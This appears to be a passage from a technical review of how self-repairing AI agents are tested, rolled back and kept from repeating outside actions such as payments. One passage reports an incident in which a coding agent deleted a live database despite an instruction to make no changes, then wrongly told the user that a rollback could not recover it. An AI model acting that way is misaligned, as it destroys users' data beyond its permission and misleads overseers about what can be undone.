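All four scores rose, but the same four tasks prompted the repair and measured it, so the results don't show whether it helps or harms performance on other tasks. The mean is still below the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75, which only the English restocking task reached. The large gap between the two restocking scores suggests the result depends on wording or luck. For the experiment, a script gave the user's consent automatically. The one swap succeeded, so the case study provides no evidence about how well the rollback works.

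### A running agent can still be wrong

MOSS's live check shows that the agent has started and responds to status commands, but not that it does its work correctly. A bank agent whose deposit tool replies "deposit received" without depositing anything would pass all four checks.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of cloud repairs in which one service had started with the wrong program file. Every container was running normally, but when a second check sent 117 requests in ten seconds, 115 of them failed. After a further repair, none of 120 requests failed. Sending requests is a better check than looking at container status, but it only shows that the service answered. For the bank agent, a developer could also have the new version make a deposit into a test account, then check the balance.

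A rollback also doesn't undo changes to stored data. Suppose the new version of a personal agent reorganizes the user's stored notes when it starts, and then fails its probes. MOSS brings back the old image but attaches the same storage, so the old code may be unable to read the reorganized notes or may misread them. A better design would copy the storage before the swap, although restoring that copy would also erase anything the user had added since.

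Once MOSS has committed to a version, the probes no longer protect the user. A fault that appears an hour later can only be added to the next batch of failures and left for another repair.

### Exposing a few users first

In a canary release, a developer with many users gives the new version to a small share of them and watches what happens. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems* argues for several safeguards before a full release.

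*Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists replays of past failures and known successes, shadow evaluation, a canary release, and continuous comparison with the old version. In shadow evaluation, the new version typically receives copies of live requests, but its actions have no effect. A shadow run has the same problem with divergence as a replay.

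A canary release also needs a rule for ending it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a repair must pass an audit on fresh cases before it enters a limited live trial. The trial has a stated stopping condition and someone with the authority to stop it. If the trial fails, the agent returns to its previous version. Lonkar hasn't tested the scheme on a real agent.

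*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that usually revises its agent's prompts and search settings once a week. Changes that pass the offline tests go live in stages. New ways of running the agent start in new, low-traffic parts of the support service before they reach the busy ones. If the live checks fail, the system returns to the previous version. Rolling back is relatively easy because the agent carries no hidden memory between sessions, and all its longer-term knowledge is in numbered versions.

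Wang and colleagues also compared the whole self-revising system with the original agent for two weeks. They assigned half the users to each and kept every user with the same agent. The self-service rate rose by 9.0 percentage points for questions and 4.8 points for cancellations, and routing accuracy rose by 30.6 points. These results are strong evidence for the system as a whole. But the system changed the prompts, the search method and the evaluation at once, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the staged release contributed.

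### How long a live trial has to run

A small canary may miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tasks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 299. The same reasoning limits what a run of clean replays can rule out. If the bank's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and the canary receives 5% of them, 299 tasks take about six days. A personal agent that handles 20 tasks a day would need 15 days, compared with MOSS's 90 seconds.

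Even then, the fault has occurred only once, and somebody still has to notice it. If the monitor detects only half of the failures, the trial needs 598 tasks. It needs many more if the old version sometimes failed too. A developer needs roughly 8,000 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level. Live trials of ordinary length therefore usually catch severe faults but often miss slight ones.

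As with replays, the tasks need to be varied. Low-traffic areas limit the harm from a bad repair, but they may lack the unusual requests that would expose it.

It is hard to split requests between two versions of a personal agent that has stored memory. There is only one user, so the developer has no second group to compare and would have to send half of that user's requests to each version. If both versions share one memory, the old version reads what the new one writes, and a fault in one can cause failures in the other. If each has its own memory, the user may tell one version about a change of address and find that the other still uses the old address. *MOSS* gives this as its reason for replacing the agent in one step, since a split would require either routing that keeps each session with one version or a difficult transfer of stored data.

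The developer could run the old version one week and the new one the next, but the user's tasks may differ between the weeks. For such an agent, most of the evidence has to come from replays before the swap and a long period of observation after it, with the old version ready to restore.

### Undoing a repair and trying another

STRATUS uses rollback as part of the search for a repair. It deals with failures in cloud services, where one agent detects the problem, another diagnoses it, a third makes changes and a fourth undoes them. The system measures how bad a state s is with a severity score:

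μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity. STRATUS records the state before a repair, runs the commands, and keeps the result only if

the system has not crashed, and μ(after) ≤ μ(before).

STRATUS undoes a repair's commands if they leave severity higher than it was at the start. For example, one repair stops a service, patches it and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 22 while the service is down, then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. If the patch uses a bad image, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS restores the original state.

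Chen and colleagues call this condition transactional no-regression. It rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- The undo operation restores the recorded state exactly.
- A single repair attempt contains at most 20 commands.

The first two lead to a simple proof that severity between attempts never rises above its starting level. Every attempt either ends with severity no higher than before or returns the system to its starting state, and agents that only read the system leave it unchanged. The limit of 20 commands keeps each attempt short.

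The proof of this guarantee assumes that only the agents change the system, but in a real outage the original fault can spread while an agent is still reading logs. The guarantee also covers only the states between attempts, so customers who use the service while a bad patch is in place experience a severity of 30, even though STRATUS later undoes the patch. And a repair that deletes data without triggering an alert doesn't raise the severity score, so STRATUS would keep the repair.

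The condition also allows a useless repair to stay, because it only requires that severity not increase. STRATUS therefore uses a separate test to decide when to stop, which checks that the original alert has cleared, user requests succeed, and all components are healthy. If any check fails, it tries again, up to nine times.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on repair problems from two benchmarks. They also ran it with only one attempt per problem, and with retries that continued from wherever the failed attempt had left the system:

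| Version | Solved in AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Solved in ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 9 |

Undoing failed repairs made a large difference on AIOpsLab, probably because each failed attempt left the system harder to fix. STRATUS solved 69.2% of these problems, compared with 46.2% for the best earlier agent with the same model, but it took about 13.5 minutes per problem, while the earlier agent took under four.

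On ITBench, STRATUS solved the same number of problems with and without undo. It solved eight of them by restarting components, which removed the artificial faults. A real configuration error would usually survive a restart. Retries without undo may also have left damage that triggered no alert, which the benchmark wouldn't have counted. The evidence that undo helps is promising, but it rests on a few cases from sets of 13 and 18 problems.

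### Repairs inside a running program

Restarting a service to apply a repair interrupts everyone who is using it, so some systems repair the program while it is still running. When an error occurs, the program pauses, a language model writes a short piece of code to correct the program's live state, and the program continues. In one version of vLLM, a program that serves language models, a single malformed image could crash the server and drop every other request. A live repair could reject that image and let the other requests continue.

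Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, tested how often such repairs work. Their benchmark, HealBench, contains 265 errors from 18 real Python projects, with a test for each error that passes once the developers' own fix is in place. They tried four repair methods with three models each. The best combination, the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra, got the program to finish the interrupted operation in 38.11% of cases, but the program passed the test in only 28.68%. So in roughly a quarter of the cases where the program finished the operation, it did the wrong thing. Each combination ran only once, and two projects supplied 62% of the errors.

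These repairs are hard to test before they take effect. In Tan and colleagues' framework, new variable values become permanent only if the repair code finishes. But the code works on the program's actual objects, such as its lists and tables, and changes to those take effect immediately. Suppose a repair empties a bank server's list of pending transactions in order to rebuild it, then fails on the next line. The list stays empty for the next attempt. Even code that the model runs only to inspect the program can leave changes behind.

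A repair that passes the test can also do harm elsewhere. Pillow, an image library, raises an error when a file is incomplete. A repair can turn on a setting that makes Pillow accept such files, but the setting also makes it skip some later integrity checks. In another case, the web browser qutebrowser failed to read a cache file. The correct fix was to report the error, but the repair also deleted the file, and the test didn't check whether the file was still there.

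HealGuard, from the same paper, tries to catch these side effects. Developers list the operations they want to protect, such as deleting files or checking images. HealGuard treats every value a repair has changed as untrusted and checks whether any could reach a protected operation. It first analyzes the program's code. If that is inconclusive, it lets the program continue and checks again just before the operation runs. It also restricts repair code to a form of Python that is easier to analyze.

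Tan and colleagues report that HealGuard flags 95 of the 545 repaired runs that passed their tests, or 17.4%. But in their detailed results, each of its two checks flags 95 runs on its own, and the percentages for both checks together imply about 167 flagged runs, or 31%. A flag means only that a changed value might reach a protected operation, so many of these repairs may have been harmless.

In a test with constructed cases, HealGuard caught all 342 unsafe repairs but also blocked 234 of 342 safe ones, a false positive rate of 68.42%. The cases came from templates built around 62 recorded repairs, so they are less varied than their number suggests. A smaller review of real repairs is more informative. Of 265 runs by one coding agent, reviewers classed 17 as unsafe, and HealGuard caught them all. It also flagged 49 of the 248 safe runs, or about 20%, so roughly three in four of its alarms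 were false.

A false alarm is often acceptable here, because the program then raises the error it would have raised anyway. However, rejecting a repair doesn't reverse what its code has already changed. If another part of the program catches the error, it continues with the altered objects. Tan and colleagues applied HealGuard's checks to saved runs, so it hasn't stopped any of these repairs in live use.

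### Rolling back or repairing again

When a new version misbehaves, the developer can return to the old one immediately or leave the new one running while preparing another repair. *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production* (Suresh, 2026) describes a system at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The system always takes the second approach.

After each release, the system counts the errors in the server's logs for 60 minutes and compares them with the previous seven days. It first removes details such as dates and identification numbers so that it can group similar errors. For each type, it calculates how surprising the new count would be if errors still arrived independently at the old average rate, λ per hour:

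P(at least k errors) = 1 − Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ e^(−λ) λⁱ / i!

After a release, the system flags a type of error if the past week's rate gives a probability below 5% of seeing that many or more. Suppose a type of error occurred 336 times in the past week, or twice an hour on average. The probability of five or more in the hour after a release is 5.3%, so the system ignores five errors. The probability of six or more is 1.7%, so it flags six. The system also flags a new type of error if it occurs repeatedly.

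An error can be flagged even when the release didn't cause it. With 50 types of error, a harmless release could produce up to 2.5 false flags on average, and an outage at another company can cause a burst of errors. A second agent therefore looks for a changed line that could have caused the error. If it finds one, a coding agent writes a fix and submits it for a person to review.

The faulty version stays live throughout this process, including the full hour before the comparison. Checking every few minutes would be faster, but repeated checks produce more false alarms unless each has a stricter threshold. Wang and colleagues made this correction when they ended LinkedIn's planned four-week comparison after two weeks.

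Suresh suggests choosing between the two responses case by case. A severe rise in errors with no clear cause may call for an immediate rollback, while a well-understood fault with an obvious fix may not. He gives no figures on how often the system finds real faults or how long the fixes take, so we can't tell from his account which response works better.

A rough calculation can help with the choice. A runtime repair replaced a version that was already failing, so a rollback brings the old failure back. Let h_new and h_old be the numbers of sessions that fail per hour under each version, t the hours until a further repair is ready, and c the number of sessions that the rollback itself would disrupt. Rolling back is better if

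(h_new − h_old) × t > c

Suppose the bank's new version fails 30 sessions an hour, the old one failed 10, and a rollback would interrupt 15 sessions. If the next repair will take four hours, a rollback prevents 80 failures and is worth it. If the repair will be ready in 20 minutes, a rollback prevents only about 7 failures, fewer than the 15 sessions it would interrupt. Failures should also count for more when they are harder to undo, since a wrong payment is much worse than an unanswered question.

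Developers usually don't know t in advance, particularly when they haven't found the cause. This favours rolling back first, because they can keep diagnosing the problem from the saved traces while customers use the old version. The main exception is when the new version has already changed stored data in a way the old one can't handle.

Sometimes neither response is fast enough. At LinkedIn, bad content could get into the index that the support agent searches, and rebuilding the index took hours. Wang and colleagues' system could instead send queries to a separate set of known-safe content, which cut the recovery time to minutes.

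## What a rollback restores and what it cannot

A rollback puts back what the checkpoint contains and leaves everything else as it is. The agent then continues with a mixture of old and current state that may never have existed before. Suppose the bank's agent corrects a customer's payment schedule, checks the new file, and writes in its conversation that the schedule is right. If a rollback restores the old file but keeps the conversation, the agent will rely on a check of the new file, which no longer exists.

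In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions. They found more work on collecting and retrieving that state than on recovering it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

### What has to go back together

An agent's state is spread over several places, and each causes a different problem if a rollback misses it.

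| Kind of state | Example | What happens if it stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "The payment schedule is correct" | The agent trusts conclusions about work that is gone |
| Memory | A note that this customer's deposits clear at once | A faulty version's note keeps misleading the restored one |
| Files | The payment schedule | The agent finds changes it doesn't remember making |
| Running processes | A server that has loaded the schedule | The server works from data that no longer match the file |
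| Configuration | Prompts, tool definitions, permissions | The restored conversation refers to tools that have changed |

If a repair is a rule in a file that the checkpoint covers, going back to an earlier checkpoint deletes the rule. This is fine if the rule caused the trouble, but a rollback for any other reason would remove a good repair by accident. The record of a failed repair should also survive the rollback, or the system may propose the same repair again. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping repairs and their test results outside the checkpoint, as MOSS does with its record of the last good image.

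Existing frameworks save quite different parts of this state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, compared five of them. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own records, such as messages and task progress. Hermes and Cline mainly save project files. E2B saves the files and memory of a whole sandbox, including its running programs. The researchers looked for five conditions that can make a resumed run go wrong:

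- **Missing state.** The checkpoint leaves out something inside the system that the agent needs, such as its files.
- **Mismatched state.** The restored parts come from different moments, like the payment schedule and the conversation about it.
- **Outdated assumptions.** The outside world has changed since the checkpoint. For example, a restored mailing list may include an employee who has since left.
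- **A different second run.** The agent repeats a step and gets another result. A test that samples cases at random may catch a defect the first time and miss it the second.
- **Forgotten effects.** An outside action still stands, but the rollback has erased the agent's record of it.

Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks in each framework, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and counted the runs in which each condition occurred:

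| Condition | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 |
| Mismatched state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 |
| Outdated assumptions | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 |
| A different second run | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 |
| Forgotten effects | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

Mismatches were common in Hermes and Cline because both can roll back files and conversations by different amounts. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, and Cline lets the user restore either one alone. E2B's snapshots avoided both kinds of internal problem but couldn't prevent the other three.

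These counts include every restored run with a gap that could affect its outcome, whether or not the gap did damage. They depend on when each framework saves a checkpoint, so they don't rank the frameworks by safety. Forgotten effects were rare mainly because few tasks used outside services.

Some outdated assumptions come from the wording of the saved state. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If the bank's agent writes that the exchange rate is good "now", that note is misleading when the agent reads it two days later. Recording the rate and the time would avoid this.

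### Restoring the conversation and the files

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that returns an agent's conversation and files to the same moment. Before each decision by the model, AgentRewind saves the pair

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

where cₜ is the context the model is about to read and sₜ is the content of the workspace, the folder the agent works in. The agent itself decides when to go back:

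1. When it is stuck, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints. Each entry summarizes what happened next.
2. It picks a checkpoint k and writes a note to take back with it, such as which ideas proved wrong and what to try instead.
3. AgentRewind stops the run and restores the files. It rebuilds the conversation up to that point from the log, without repeating any tool calls.
4. It adds the new note, along with those from earlier rewinds, to the restored conversation. The agent then continues from there.

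If M is the set of all notes so far, the agent restarts from

c′ₖ = Inject(cₖ, M), s′ₖ = sₖ

so the files are exactly as they were, while the conversation also contains what the agent learned from the abandoned attempts.

In one test, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were damaged on purpose, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that carried on created new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and it never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the library repairs, and used the right setting.

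Zhuang and colleagues compared these strategies on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement that isn't met. The run ends when everything passes or when five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| After a failed submission, the agent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
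|---|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Starts again with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Can rewind with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The advantage over starting again with GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance, but the other differences in the table are too large to be explained by chance. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and resumed two copies of each. The copies that could rewind solved 30% of the tasks, while those that could only continue solved 8%.

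They also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files go back, conversation stays | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Both go back, but without notes | 51.2% |
| Conversation goes back, files stay | 43.9% |

Restoring only the conversation was much worse than continuing without a rewind. The changes made during the abandoned attempt remain, but the agent has lost most of its record of them. Rewinding without notes was also worse than continuing, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes until it reached the limit of five failures. A developer who can restore only part of an agent's state may therefore get better results by letting a struggling run continue.

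MettleBench suits AgentRewind in some ways. Many of its tasks involve steps that ordinary tools can't undo, and the agent gets reliable feedback after every submission, which a deployed bank agent usually wouldn't. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind solved 83.1%, continuing solved 78.7% (about four fewer tasks), and starting again solved 70.8%.

AgentRewind restores only the workspace, so it can't restore the state of a program that runs outside it. Within the workspace, it leaves files of passwords and other secrets as they are and deletes caches instead of restoring them. If the workspace is a Git repository, a rewind restores the files but not the commit history.

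DeltaBox, a sandbox that Dong and colleagues presented in 2026, restores running processes as well as files. Copying a sandbox's full memory after every step would be slow and use a lot of storage, so DeltaBox is designed to make frequent snapshots practical. Its developers describe checkpoint and rollback times as "millisecond-level". But DeltaBox provides only the snapshots, so another program has to choose which checkpoint to restore and carry any notes back to it.

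### A deleted database that came back

A rollback can also restore a live database if the operator has kept copies. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then told him a rollback couldn't recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and that the company was separating development databases from live ones.

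The recovery was possible because Replit controlled both the database and its backups. Lemkin might have lost the data if he had believed the agent, which was wrong about the platform it was running on. An operator should test a rollback in advance to learn what it restores, rather than ask the agent after something has gone wrong.

### An invoice paid twice

No backup helps with an action that has already reached another organization. Suppose an agent has approval to pay a supplier's invoice for $900. It pays, and then a later step fails:

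| Step | What the agent's state shows | Total paid to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The system saves a checkpoint | Approved, unpaid | $0 |
| The agent pays | Paid | $900 |
| A later step fails, and the system rolls back | Approved, unpaid | $900 |
| The agent continues | Paid | $1,800 |

Every part of this system worked as designed. The rollback restored the checkpoint correctly, and the agent paid an invoice that was marked unpaid in its records.

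Saving a new checkpoint straight after the payment shortens the dangerous interval, but the system can still fail between the payment and the save. If the system records the payment before making it, a failure between those steps can leave an invoice marked as paid when the supplier has received nothing. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. Acting first led to a wrong result in 90 workflows, and recording first in 93. These figures show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem, but they don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers placed the interruption in the gap on purpose.

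*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in all of them. CrewAI users reported e-mails being sent again, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. Google's documentation for its agent framework warns that a rewind doesn't undo outside effects. None of the frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. However, the survey doesn't show how often rollbacks cause the duplicates, because some have other causes, such as a feature in the voice-agent framework LiveKit that starts generating replies early.

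### Three defences and their limits

**A record of released effects** is a log of the agent's outside actions, and a rollback leaves this log unchanged. Before the agent pays an invoice, the harness logs the intended payment, and afterwards it adds the receipt. If the restored agent tries to pay the same invoice again, the harness finds the entry and returns the old receipt without contacting the bank.

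The log misses any action that bypasses it, such as a payment the agent makes through a shell command that the harness doesn't monitor. It is also inconclusive if the system stopped after writing the first entry but before receiving the receipt. In that case the payment may have gone through, and the harness has to check with the bank.

It can also be hard to decide whether a new call repeats an old one. ACRFence, a design by Zheng and colleagues, is a log that uses a small language model to make this decision. The model ignores details that normally change, such as timestamps, and compares those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. If the two calls mean the same thing, ACRFence returns the recorded reply. If they differ, it blocks the new call until someone confirms that the agent is meant to do something different. It also warns the agent when the agent is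 about to reuse a one-time approval. Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the model would be wrong. It could, for example, mistake this month's rent payment for a repeat of last month's.

With **a request key**, the service checks for repeated requests instead of the harness. The harness attaches a unique label to the payment request, and if another request arrives with the same label, the bank returns the earlier result and moves no money. This works even if the first reply was lost, so the harness can retry without knowing whether the payment went through.

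The service has to support such keys, and the repeated request has to carry the same one. Ordinary software usually reuses the key because it resends the same request, but a restored agent writes a new request. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the model chose the reference number for each transfer, and a simulated bank used that number to detect duplicates. After each of ten restores, the model chose a new number and the bank made a second transfer. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. So the harness, not the model, should create the key and store it where a rollback can't erase it.

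The harness can also calculate the key from the content of the call, but then a small change in wording produces a new key and lets a duplicate through. Conversely, if a customer wants to send two payments of $50 to the same person, both calls may get the same key, and the bank will ignore the second.

**A compensating action** offsets an effect that has already happened, for example by refunding the extra $900. It doesn't require the service to recognise duplicates, but the harness needs a record of the first payment that survives the rollback.

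Many actions have effects that a rollback can't fully undo. An apology doesn't make the recipient of a confidential e-mail forget it, and cancelling a flight may cost a fee. If a duplicate payment empties the account, other payments may bounce before the refund arrives. The refund can also fail, and then a person has to fix what remains.

### How well retries and request keys work

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope when a service carries out an action but its reply gets lost. They ran each of 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, with and without this fault, using the same random seed for both runs. Comparing the two runs distinguishes agents that recover badly from agents that can't do the task at all.

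Agents using two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of fault-free runs. In the cases where they had succeeded, they recovered from a lost reply only 46.7% of the time. Repeating the call produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials. Request keys reduced this only to 45.4%, because only three of the 12 services recognised them, though those three produced no duplicates.

Sah and colleagues then tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and made all 12 services recognise the keys. The recovery rate rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. The few remaining failures came from empty or invalid model replies. This is strong evidence that service support matters more than the choice of model. But UndoBench doesn't test restoring a checkpoint, and it calculates each key from the content of the call, so 97.2% is probably too optimistic for rollbacks.

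Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. On four multi-step tasks, Sah and colleagues interrupted the action before it began, partway through, or after it had finished but before the reply arrived. They also tested a method that checks the service's current state before retrying. These tests added no support for request keys beyond what the services originally had.

| Method | Before the action | Part of the way through | After the action, reply lost |
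|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Repeat it with a request key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check first, then repeat if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

When a failure comes before the action, all three methods do equally well because there is nothing to duplicate. When it comes after the action, checking first is clearly better. Half-finished actions are the hardest, and checking helped with only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment where the agent could see that the new service already existed. In a file-storage task, the query didn't show that part of the upload had arrived. In a task with the version-control program Git, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and the recovery method had no step for removing it. An agent therefore needs to be able to repair half-finished actions as well as detect them.

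UndoBench leaves compensating actions out of the comparison because its services had no registered opposites for their operations.

### Undoing one action with another

*Robust Agent Compensation* describes a system, RAC, that keeps the log and carries out the compensating actions. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. RAC works like this:

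1. It intercepts every tool call and writes an entry in a permanent log before the tool runs. It adds the result afterwards.
2. If a call fails for what looks like a temporary reason, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
4. If there is none, RAC uses the log to work out which actions depended on which, and undoes the later ones first.
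5. For each action, it looks up the opposite, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes the details it needs, such as the booking reference, from the log.
6. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so that the agent doesn't charge the customer for a trip that no longer exists.

RAC first looks for these pairs in the tools' own definitions, then in the developer's settings, and asks a language model only if both are missing. It takes the order of the rollback from the log rather than from the model's memory, which is more predictable than asking the agent to undo its own actions. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and tokens than recovery methods based on language models.

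RAC's weakest assumption is that a tool with no known opposite has no side effects. This is true of a tool that looks up the weather but not of one that sends e-mail. RAC would skip the e-mail during a rollback, although it is one of the effects that most need a person's attention. A developer could label each tool as harmless, reversible or irreversible, and have RAC alert someone if the log contains an irreversible action.

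A lost reply can look like a temporary error, so RAC's retry might book a second flight unless the airline recognises the duplicate. The published algorithm also stops and reports an error if a compensating action fails. If the hotel refuses the cancellation, for example, RAC never tries to cancel the flight, and both bookings stand until someone intervenes.

### Checking a restore before allowing it

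A system could also refuse any restore that might lead to a forbidden action. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, present an algorithm that determines exactly whether a restore might do so, for tasks with a known structure. The algorithm also covers splitting a run into branches (a fork) and joining them again (a merge).

In the paper's example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, and authorizes payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored agent has no record of the approval or the payment, so it might ask for a second approval or pay L as well.

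The checker works from an execution record that the agent can't change and a rollback doesn't touch. The record contains the results the task must still be able to reach, the approvals and payments already authorized, and the rules in force. It also shows which calls refer to the same action. When the agent asks for a restore, the checker does the following:

1. It works out from the record what the task would look like after the restore.
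2. It lists every order of calls that would complete the task without breaking the rules, counting what has already been authorized.
3. It removes any order that could, part of the way through, leave a required result with no permitted way to finish. It repeats this until there is nothing more to remove.
4. If no order is left, it rejects the restore and supplies a proof that no safe way exists. Otherwise, the agent may follow any of the remaining orders.
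5. It checks the record once more and switches to the new rules in a single step, so that a call in progress follows either the old rules or the new ones.

In the laptop example, a repeated request for approval reuses the approval the school has already given. The rules forbid paying both suppliers, so the agent can't go on to pay L.

The third step matters when two plans are safe separately but not together. Suppose a software team must be able to release software in two ways: normally, where someone approves it before the agent deploys it, and in an emergency, where the agent deploys it first and files a report afterwards. A normal release becomes impossible if the system lets the agent deploy first, and an emergency release is impossible if it doesn't. The checker therefore rejects a change that requires both options to stay open, even though each plan obeys the rules.

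The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Every tool call has to go through the trusted system, and someone has to register the possible calls and state which ones refer to the same action. If two calls to pay one invoice have different identities in the record, the checker will treat them as separate payments. The outside services also have to detect duplicate requests or report what they have done when queried, because the checker controls what the agent may request but not what happens at the bank. A purchasing process with fixed steps could meet these conditions, but they are much harder to meet for an agent that invents its steps as it goes, since the system rejects any call that doesn't match a registered one.
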